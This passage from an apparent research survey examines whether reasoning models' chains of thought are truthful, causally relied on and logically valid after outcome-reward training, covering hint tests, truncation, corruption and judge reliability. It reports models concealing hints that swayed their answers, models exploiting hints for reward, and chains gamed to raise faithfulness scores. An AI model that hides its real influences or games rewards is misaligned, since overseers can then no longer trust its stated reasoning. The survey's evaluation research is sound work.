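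### False facts in rewarded chains

Atmakuru and Goyal examined the chains that models write during reinforcement learning. They trained six open models using GRPO with an outcome reward on questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles. For QuALITY, they first trained the models on the stories and articles, then asked the questions without supplying the texts.

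Chains that led to right answers contained many false statements. An automated judge labelled every sentence in 200 such chains for each model and question set, and found falsehoods in 27–46% of sentences on TriviaQA and 44–55% on QuALITY. These rates are less certain than the 98% precision mentioned above suggests, because that figure came from a hand check of individual claims that had already failed a web search. Even so, many rewarded chains clearly failed the requirement that their facts be true.

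GRPO reinforces the whole of a right-answer response, so it should make these false statements more likely too. To test this, Atmakuru and Goyal turned false claims into multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the false claim and three alternatives. They defined the memorisation score of a claim as

m = (average recall after the claim appeared in training) − (recall just before)

where recall is how often the model chose the false claim. The average score was 4.83 percentage points for claims in rewarded chains, but only 0.17 for claims the models made about questions outside the training set. For claims from chains with wrong answers, most scores were below zero. This pattern is good evidence that the reward caused the increase and that the models weren't just becoming more confident in everything.

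The effect was strongest on hard questions, where few responses were right. This fits with GRPO giving rare successes a larger advantage. The models also became less likely to reject a false claim. When Atmakuru and Goyal offered "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had rewarded the claim. Another pass through the training questions generally didn't undo the memorisation.

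On TriviaQA, models memorised false claims they had retracted in the chain about as strongly as those they hadn't. The paper illustrates such a retraction with a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona, takes this back and then answers the question correctly. If a chain says Le Fanu wrote *Dracula* and then corrects this to Stoker, it shouldn't count as failed inference, because its conclusion rests on a true fact. But the false sentence still matters to an auditor if the chain is going to be rewarded, because the model may memorise it.

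The practical harm is uncertain, because picking a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and many questions didn't include the truth among the options. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA items, 39 included it. On these 39, the model's choices of the truth fell from 27 to 15 during training, while its choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14. This is worrying, but the sample is small.

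Meanwhile, over two passes through the training questions, accuracy on new questions rose by an average of 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 on QuALITY. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model's answers more accurate while strengthening some of its false beliefs. Atmakuru and Goyal didn't measure whether false statements became more or less common in the chains overall, which requires comparing models before and after training.

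### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

Wu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for medical questions in *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??*. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 clinical cases, using SFT on example chains, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, or both. They scored the chains these models wrote on two measures.

#### Knowledge Index

The Knowledge Index is the share of steps in a chain that agree with a medical reference. GPT-4o divides the chain into steps, extracts the medical knowledge in each and turns it into a search query. It then compares the step with what the search finds in medical textbooks. If c_i is 1 when step i agrees and 0 when it doesn't, a chain with t steps has

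Knowledge Index = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_t) / t

Across five medical tests, the index averaged 49.7% for the base model, 60.2% after reinforcement learning alone and 63.4% after SFT alone. Wu and colleagues elsewhere report a gain from reinforcement learning of 12.4 points, but the difference between these scores is 10.5 points.

So a reward for right answers made the stated facts more accurate, even though it didn't check them. Wu and colleagues think reinforcement learning taught the model to avoid chains with false facts and added little new knowledge. In one of their examples, about hearing loss caused by chemotherapy, a model trained with SFT alone named the drug carboplatin and described its mechanism incorrectly. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model correctly named cisplatin. The example fits their explanation, but it would fit equally well if the model had become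 better at recalling the drug's properties.

The base model had not been trained to answer questions, which could also explain part of the 10.5-point gain. If its chains were disorganised, GPT-4o may have struggled to extract their claims and match them to a textbook. The results for models already trained with SFT are therefore more informative. The table gives averages over the same five tests.

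| Model | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with SFT | 52.8% | 63.4% | 2.347 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.2% | 2.348 |
| Distilled model with SFT | 38.1% | 56.5% | 2.249 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 31.5% | 54.3% | 2.309 |

For the first model, answer accuracy rose by more than 7 points while the Knowledge Index rose by less than 1. Such a small improvement in the facts stated can't easily explain the gain in accuracy. On PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.4% while the index fell from 59.7% to 55.0%. The distilled model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains before its medical training, got worse on both measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on mathematics and code conflicted with the medical material.

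These results are consistent with the finding that models memorise rewarded falsehoods, because training can raise the share of true statements while making particular false ones more likely. But the effect ranged from a large gain to a small loss depending on the starting model, so the results give little support to the idea that rewarding right answers reliably makes chains more truthful.

#### Information Gain

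The other measure, Information Gain, is meant to capture the quality of reasoning. It scores each step by how much it helps a separate language model, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, predict the right answer. Using a separate model avoids having a model grade its own chains.

After each step, Wu and colleagues calculate the probability P_i that this reader assigns to the right answer, given the question and the first i steps. They convert it to perplexity, a measure of surprise. For an answer of N tokens,

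PPL_i = P_i^(−1/N)

A lower perplexity means the reader assigns the right answer a higher probability. The gain from step i is PPL_(i−1) − PPL_i, and the chain's score is the average gain per step.

A false step can score highly if it points towards the right answer. Suppose that "Ireland" is a single token and that the reader initially gives it a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. The true step "Bram Stoker wrote *Dracula*" might raise the probability to 0.25 and lower the perplexity to 4, a gain of 6. The false step "*Dracula* is by the Dublin writer Sheridan Le Fanu" might raise the probability to 0.5, since it mentions Dublin, and lower the perplexity to 2, a gain of 8. The true statement that the novel begins in Transylvania could have a negative gain. Wu and colleagues pair Information Gain with a check on the facts because it measures only how strongly a step points towards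 the right answer.

The score is also sensitive to the number of steps. When we add up the gains, every intermediate perplexity cancels, leaving

Information Gain = (PPL_0 − PPL_t) / t

The score depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. If GPT-4o divides the same chain into eight steps instead of four, the chain's score halves.

In medicine, Information Gain was 0.39 for the base model, 0.42 after reinforcement learning and 0.22 after SFT. One of Wu and colleagues' main conclusions is that reinforcement learning improves reasoning and SFT harms it, partly by adding redundant steps. But a longer chain would score lower even if it left the reader equally confident of the right answer, so the lower score after SFT may reflect less efficient chains rather than worse logic.

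The difference in scale is also puzzling, since the table above gives about 2.35 for the base model with SFT. The distilled model's Information Gain rose during reinforcement learning while its accuracy and Knowledge Index fell. The Knowledge Index results are therefore more useful for judging factual inference. Information Gain also can't show whether the model that wrote a step relied on it, because a different model does the scoring.

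### Errors on facts the model knows

When an audit finds a false claim, the natural assumption is that the model didn't know better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, found that this is often wrong. They gave 2,500 mathematics problems to two small Qwen3 models and had a larger model examine the failures:

1. It compared each final answer with the reference answer and set aside the chains that were right.
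2. In each remaining chain, it found the first sentence that led the reasoning astray.
3. It classified the sentence either as contradicting something earlier in the problem or chain, or as false in itself.
4. If the sentence was false in itself, it rewrote the point as a separate question, and Hu and colleagues put this to the original model with none of the earlier text.

If the model now answered correctly, they concluded that it had known the fact and that the surrounding text had caused the error. Such errors made up nearly 70% of the failures. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, these errors occurred in 22.8% of all problems, while gaps in knowledge occurred in 3.8%. A second judge from a different developer gave similar figures of 21.0% and 4.4%.

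The "facts" here are mostly steps of arithmetic and algebra, so the percentages may not apply to facts about birthplaces and authors. Hu and colleagues also examined only chains with wrong answers. Asking a separate question gives the model a second try, so a model that gets a calculation right half the time will often fail in the chain and then answer the separate question correctly by chance, regardless of the surrounding text.

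An experiment by Hu and colleagues makes interference more plausible. They added irrelevant conditions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without changing the answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%, and the accuracy of a version trained to write longer chains fell from 94.8% to 81.5%. Irrelevant text can evidently cause errors on problems that a model can otherwise solve.

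The method suggests an addition to a factual audit. When a chain contains a false claim, the evaluator can ask the model about it separately, several times and in neutral words. If a model credits *Dracula* to Le Fanu in its chain but reliably answers "Bram Stoker" when asked who wrote the book, a lack of knowledge can't explain the mistake. The model may have already settled on "Ireland" and chosen an Irish writer to fit, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer in the cosine example. Distraction could also produce this error, so an evaluator would need to check whether such mistakes tend to favour the answer the model goes on to give.

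Running the test before and after reinforcement learning would also help explain a change in the number of false claims. If the model mainly stops making false claims about facts it previously couldn't recall when asked about them on their own, its recall has improved. If it mainly stops misstating facts it could already recall reliably when asked that way, it has become better at using what it knows while reasoning, which is closer to an improvement in inference.

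## Testing whether the answer depends on the chain

A chain of thought can consist entirely of true facts and still have no effect on the model's answer. Researchers test for this by cutting chains short or altering their steps and seeing whether the answer changes. They also plant hints in questions and check whether the hints appear in the chain, which shows whether the chain includes what influenced the answer.

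### Cutting the chain short

The simplest test is to stop a chain partway through and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same as after the full chain, the answer didn't depend on the rest. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' internal states, and had another model judge whether each partial chain had reached an answer.

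On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that mostly requires recall, the forced answers and the probes often matched the final answer from the start of the chain. The outside reader couldn't identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast between the tests was much sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS.

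In one MMLU example, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through the four options three times, although the probe had put more than 90% confidence in the final answer before the chain began. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. Within the R1 family, the probes could identify the final answer earlier in larger models, probably because larger models store more knowledge. A strong model may therefore often not need its chain to answer an easy factual question, although it may still have made the inference internally, as in the Dallas example.

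An answer can also depend on the chain only up to a certain point. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located such a point in the chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote for AIME problems. At a corruption level of 20%, altering numbers before that point left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, and altering numbers after it did so in 95%. After that point, the model often appeared to challenge or recheck its answer.

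### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Qinan Yu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, turns the truncation test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a chain of T tokens,

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

Here p_k is the probability that the model assigns to its final answer when it has to answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the model's answer and anything else, so

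JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose we cut a chain about *Dracula* at four points instead of after every token:

| Last sentence before the cut | Probability of "Ireland" | Divergence from the full chain |
|---|---|---|
| "I need to find the author's birthplace." | 0.2 | 0.40 |
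| "Bram Stoker wrote *Dracula*." | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| "Stoker came from Dublin." | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Dublin is in Ireland." | 0.9 | 0 |

The CIR is (0.40 + 0.15 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.14. If the model had given "Ireland" a probability of 0.9 from the start, the CIR would be 0.

Because the score is an average, it can be low even when the beginning of the chain is essential. If the model followed these four sentences with 16 more that double-checked the answer without changing its probability, the CIR would drop to about 0.03. This probably doesn't explain why many scores in the study were low, since longer chains tended to have higher CIR in the smallest model tested.

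The other metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether the chain is clear enough for someone else to follow. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the verifier reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A chain consisting only of "I'll recall who wrote the book and where they came from" should score 0, because the verifier can't name a country without seeing the question. A chain in which *Dracula* is wrongly attributed to Le Fanu of Dublin could score 1, so a high SR doesn't guarantee that the facts are true.

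### What outcome rewards do to both measures

The Stanford researchers used GRPO with an outcome reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

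Tasks with low scores before training usually had low scores afterwards, which suggests that the reward mostly strengthened chains that were already useful. Some chains became empty. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B wrote "reasoning process here", placeholder text copied from its instructions.

A control experiment supports the conclusion that many answers did not depend on the chain. The researchers repeated the training but told the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained with chains was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained without them. Where at least one measure had ended high, it was about 18 points more accurate. This comparison is more convincing than the truncation scores alone because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to an unnaturally shortened chain.

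The decline has exceptions. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, more tasks ended with a higher SR, although some still had a CIR near 0. As with R1 on MMLU and GPQA, chains seem to matter most when a model can't find the answer without them.

None of these models had more than 7 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks supplied everything needed to solve them, whereas factual questions also require recall. The closest factual counterpart is the experiment by Yang, Zang and colleagues, in which models got much better at one-hop questions without writing any chain. An outcome reward on such questions does little to make a model rely on its chain. It should do more on questions that require combining several facts, but the study didn't measure CIR on them.

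### Corrupting the steps

Researchers can also insert a mistake into the chain, such as changing Stoker's birthplace from "Dublin" to "Cardiff". A model that relies on the altered sentence should then answer "Wales".

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that models had answered correctly, altered one step in the chain of thought, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 22.3% on MMLU. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

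The figure for global facts suggests that chains can strongly affect answers to factual questions a model finds hard, but it doesn't show that the original chain produced the original answer. Some of the alterations confidently asserted a wrong option, which could sway a model whose correct answer was only a guess. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a related problem in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When a chain ended with a line such as "The answer is X", the models tended to copy that line regardless of the reasoning before it. So if an experimenter changes "Dublin" to "Cardiff" but leaves a later sentence that names Ireland, an unchanged answer reveals little about whether the model relied on the chain.

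An unchanged answer can also mean that the model corrected the mistake. A model that reads "Cardiff", writes that Stoker actually came from Dublin and answers "Ireland" is clearly using its chain. Jia and Mu tried to use a judging model to separate such corrections from cases where the model ignored the error. Depending on how they worded its instructions, the judging model classified from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations that didn't follow the error as ignoring it.

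They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed errors much less often, in 2.7% of cases on MMLU, and attributed this to reinforcement learning. But that model was distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the result is evidence about imitation.

Replacing a step with irrelevant text avoids suggesting a wrong answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) took a step from around the point where the model appeared to have settled on its answer and replaced it with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The exception was an 8.8-point drop on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems in which each step depends closely on earlier ones.

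### Training on chains from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether chains need to be relevant to the problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a chain and the correct path. The chain was a record of A*, a standard search algorithm, solving the maze, and a program could check every step. For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the chains so that each maze was paired with the chain for a different maze.

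The models trained on shuffled records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. On one type of maze, accuracy was 79.9% with correct records, 83.3% with shuffled ones and 10.0% with none. The models evidently benefited from writing records in the right format, even though the records described another maze.

The researchers then applied GRPO with a reward for correct paths. In a model trained on correct records of cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with fully valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In a model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and that share rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. So an outcome reward can improve answers while making the accompanying reasoning much worse, but it doesn't always do so.

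Applying the maze results to factual questions is risky because the maze is already in the prompt, so the models don't have to recall anything, and they had never learned ordinary language. In factual recall, the content of a chain seems to matter, since Gekhman and colleagues found that relevant facts helped much more than filler. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report results broadly similar to the maze results from fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen3-8B, and from related work on question answering.

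### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the researcher asks a model the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one that favours a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is Romania." If the model switches to "Romania", the hint evidently influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the model acknowledges this in its chain of thought or presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

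The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's (2026) summary in *Lie to Me*. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward at first made models somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, but the improvement levelled off. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

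Young tested 12 open reasoning models with up to 685 billion parameters on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, with no clear relationship to model size. R1 acknowledged 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints, a possibly updated version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

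The measured acknowledgement rate also depends heavily on the judge. For hints that cited a professor, the rate was 53.9% when one model judged the responses and 97.3% when a combination of keyword matching and three other models judged the same responses. Rates are therefore hard to compare between studies, and comparisons before and after training need the same hints and the same judge.

In *CRoS*, a University of North Carolina study, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with Gemma-3-4B. After reinforcement learning with an outcome reward on logic and number puzzles, acknowledgement fell slightly, from 20.2% to 18.8%. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a larger effect from training a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, so the model could earn a high reward without doing the arithmetic. As training went on, the model followed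 wrong hints much more often but rarely mentioned them. An association between a novel's setting and its author's birthplace could work the same way if it usually gives the right answer during training.

A chain that leaves out a hint can still affect the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) planted hints in multi-step questions, including some from StrategyQA. When a hint changed a small model's answer, the chain left it out at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced those chains with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one.

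Zaman and Srivastava argue that many such chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled 16 chains per question from Gemma-3-4B, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90%. This is a lenient test, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its chains would reach about the same figure. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, sampling more chains made little difference.

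### Training models to use their chains

The Stanford researchers tried two ways to make chains matter more. One was to do a little SFT before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near 0, had OpenAI's o3-mini write example chains, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate those chains with the final answers removed. The table gives approximate results after reinforcement learning.

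| Example chains | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without example chains and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of them. The examples also showed the model how to solve the tasks, so greater reliance on the chain may not explain the higher accuracy.

More SFT doesn't reliably make a model's reasoning more faithful. *RFEval* (2026), which inserts misleading reasoning into chains and checks how models respond, compared published versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. In one family, the version trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning scored 46.3 for faithfulness, while the version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 58.7. Developers' large SFT datasets may have a different effect from a few dozen carefully chosen chains.

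The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A stricter version of SR that removed paraphrases of the question also rose, so the model wasn't just repeating the question to help the verifier.

But an answer can depend on a chain that makes no sense. One model trained with the CIR reward had to find the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and concluded that the answer was 557.

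*CRoS* found a more general problem with rewarding CIR. With this reward, Gemma-3-4B's chains averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the outcome reward alone, and only 30% explicitly derived the answer. A model can raise its CIR by leaving useful information until late in the chain, or by making its answer less stable. Accuracy was 2 points lower than with the outcome reward on the kinds of puzzle used in training, and 7.6 points lower (34.2% compared with 41.8%) on other kinds. The Stanford study may have missed this loss of accuracy because it trained and tested on the same tasks.

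Yu and colleagues therefore propose shuffling the steps. Their score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original chain, minus the average after shuffled versions. Rewarding this score raised accuracy on the other puzzles to 46.8% and hint acknowledgement to 34.0%. But the score would be a poor test of whether an answer depends on a short factual chain. "Stoker wrote *Dracula*", "Stoker came from Dublin" and "Dublin is in Ireland" support the same conclusion in any order, so the score could be near 0 even if the model relied on all three.

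Greater reliance on the chain also had drawbacks. The model trained with the shuffling reward followed hints about twice as often as the original model. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions a model should decline to answer, its refusal rate fell from 70.2% to 64.9%, while training with the outcome reward alone lowered it only to 68.7%. The researchers suggest that such a model may guess while reasoning and then give that guess as its answer when it should abstain. On factual questions, this could lead to more hallucinations.

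## Judging whether the steps support the answer

An answer can depend on a chain of thought that makes no sense, like the one that filled two lists with arbitrary numbers and concluded 557. So an evaluator also has to check that each step follows from the earlier ones. Mathematics is the easiest place to start, because a solution contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it. With a factual chain, the evaluator also has to look up the premises.

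### What pass@k hides

Wen and colleagues tested CoT-Pass@K on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook it. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in many models and therefore argued that the training adds no new reasoning.

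At large k, though, pass@k is a weak test on AIME problems. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%, chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions and found that flawed working inflated pass@k more than it inflated the accuracy of the single answer that a scoring model ranked highest.

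To compute CoT-Pass@K, Wen and colleagues used a small distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It checked each chain three times, and they reported separate results for chains it marked correct at least once, at least twice and all three times. By this measure, the trained model scored higher than the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, whose answers the base model couldn't have memorised because they were published after its training data ended.

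In one of the paper's examples of what the judge was filtering out, the base model reached the right answer from wrong counts. The problem is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The right count is 115 of the 256 colourings. The base model counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four, but the true numbers are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, and the nine colourings with fewer blue corners bring the total to 115. The errors may have cancelled by luck, but a model that had seen the answer and was adjusting its counts to reach it would write the same thing.

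The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve within a few tries. It disappeared on Minerva, which includes many physics problems with free-form answers. Yao and colleagues also compared the same two models on factual questions, and the trained one did worse on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Even if the training improved reasoning on the AIME, it evidently didn't make the model better at answering factual questions.

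### Right answers from unsound work

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward and examined the flaws that remained. Four annotators read its solutions to competition problems and found six kinds of unsound working behind right answers. The table gives the number of cases of each kind, with an invented example of the same flaw for the *Dracula* or *Things Fall Apart* question.

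| Kind | In mathematics | On a factual question | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | Infers a birthplace from a nationality without asking whether the author emigrated | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | Credits *Dracula* to Le Fanu, who was also Irish | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for every n | Notes that two other Gothic novelists were Irish and concludes that this one was | 21 |
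| Miracle step | Writes the right value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | Discusses Transylvania at length, then answers "Ireland" | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | Assumes that Achebe was born where his novel is set | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | Gets Stoker's year of birth wrong | 15 |

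Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A wrong year of birth doesn't affect the argument for Ireland, but a miracle step means the chain has no argument for its answer. A single figure for "flawed chains" counts both, so comparing figures across studies requires knowing what each judge counted as a flaw.

### Testing for a remembered answer

Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from remembered answers. To test this, they made the model answer without any working and listed its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on the list for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flawed solutions. Across their four sets of problems, it was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems. Sixty-four random numbers would include the answer to an AIME problem about 6% of the time.

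So the model clearly has some access to answers without a chain, but it is less certain that this is memory. For a problem whose answer is 540, the list included 480, 600, 840, 900, 960 and 1,200, which looks more like a rough idea of the answer. Mang and colleagues think memorisation contributes but acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. The comparison would be more informative if it included problems that the model had solved with sound reasoning, since the right answer might be on the list just as often for those.

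The probe is easy to adapt to factual questions, but only if the evaluator looks at just the top one or two answers, because a list of 64 countries would nearly always include a correct answer such as Ireland.

### Rewarding the working

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a 10-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. The rubric has to be fair to any valid method and to target the known kinds of flaw, for instance by requiring explicit links between steps.
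2. Gemini uses the rubrics to mark solutions by weaker and stronger models.
3. A small model learns to predict these marks from the problem, the rubric and the solution.
4. During reinforcement learning, the small model's mark serves as the reward.

Verified Pass@1024, which is CoT-Pass@K with Gemini as the judge, rose from 26.7% to 62.6% on the 2024 AIME, or from about 8 of the 30 problems to about 19. Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%, so the rubrics also helped the model find answers it had been missing. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the model writing out more of its working.

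The 71% figure probably makes the method look better than it is. Mang and colleagues excluded from this count any flawed solution that Gemini had given full marks, because a rubric reward can't correct a flaw that the rubric doesn't catch. But those are the flaws that training on rubric marks doesn't discourage.

The effect looks smaller in their human labels, which they collected to test Gemini as a judge. People found flawed working behind 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 right answers (38%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%), a difference that could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions (304, up from 251), but by this measure most of the benefit came from solving more problems, and its right answers were only slightly more likely to have sound working behind them.

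### How both results can be true

Wen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with no reinforcement learning and found that an outcome reward makes sound reasoning more common. Mang and colleagues compared an outcome reward with a more demanding one and found that the outcome reward leaves a lot of unsound reasoning in place. These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons.

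Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) roughly make both comparisons in *Beyond Correctness*. They used Claude to judge the reasoning behind Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right answers. It labeled the reasoning as flawed for 26% of them before reinforcement learning, 8% after training with an outcome reward, and 6% when step scores also helped decide which responses to train on. The 26% comes from a different sample of responses than the other two figures, so the size of the first drop is uncertain.

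Wen and colleagues' own training run is also consistent with this. CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME rose within the first 20 steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those responses still had flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can do little to correct those flaws, because it gives nearly all the responses to these questions the same score.

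*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports one small counterexample, in a model with only half a billion parameters trained on school mathematics. The share of its chains that were logically well formed fell from 56% to 40% with an outcome reward and to 22% with a reward for matching the steps of a reference solution, but rose to 60% with a mixture of the two. The test used only 45 questions, so the drop from 56% to 40% amounts to about seven chains.

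### Newer models

In 2025, Mang and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates were not typical, because the team had chosen problems that their own small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave 79 difficult physics questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and looked for the first false step in each solution. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. This percentage overstates how often the argument failed, because any false claim counted, even one in an approach the model tried and dropped.

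The labels were also hard to settle. Physicists and a panel of AI models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 cases. Physics is somewhat closer to factual questions than pure mathematics, since its premises include claims about the world. But Yeadon and colleagues removed questions that mainly tested recall, so these rates apply to derivations.

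### How far to trust the judge

Most of these results depend on a language model's verdicts. Suppose a judge passes a share f of flawed chains and rejects a share r of sound ones. If a share s of the chains is really sound, it will approve a share

a = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f

and solving for s gives

s = (a − f) / (1 − r − f).

In Mang and colleagues' test, Gemini approved 9 of the 304 chains that people called flawed, so f was about 3%. It rejected 93 of the 555 that people called sound, so r was about 17%. It approved 55% of all the chains, and applying the formula corrects this to 65%, which matches the share that people called sound. An evaluator who has measured a judge's error rates on a sample can apply the same correction to chains that nobody has read, as long as they resemble the sample.

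The correction doesn't work for CoT-Pass@K at large K, because one approved chain is enough to count as a success. If a judge passes 1% of flawed chains, and a model writes 1,024 flawed chains with right answers, the chance that the judge passes at least one is 1 − 0.99^1024, or about 99.997%. At Gemini's rate of 3%, the chance reaches 50% after 23 such chains.

Requiring three approvals may not solve this, because a judge that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again. If its mistakes were independent, three approvals would cut a 1% error rate to one in a million. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 olympiad proofs that all contained critical errors. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor supplying a correct solution fixed the problem.

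False passes alone can't easily explain Wen and colleagues' main result. The base model wrote more flawed chains with right answers, so false passes should have helped it and narrowed the gap between it and the trained model. But a judge that preferred the trained model's style could have created a gap. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that cheaper judges of proofs were either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader built on OpenAI's o3 made the most mistakes on o3's solutions, and that it often treated fatal gaps in proofs as minor omissions.

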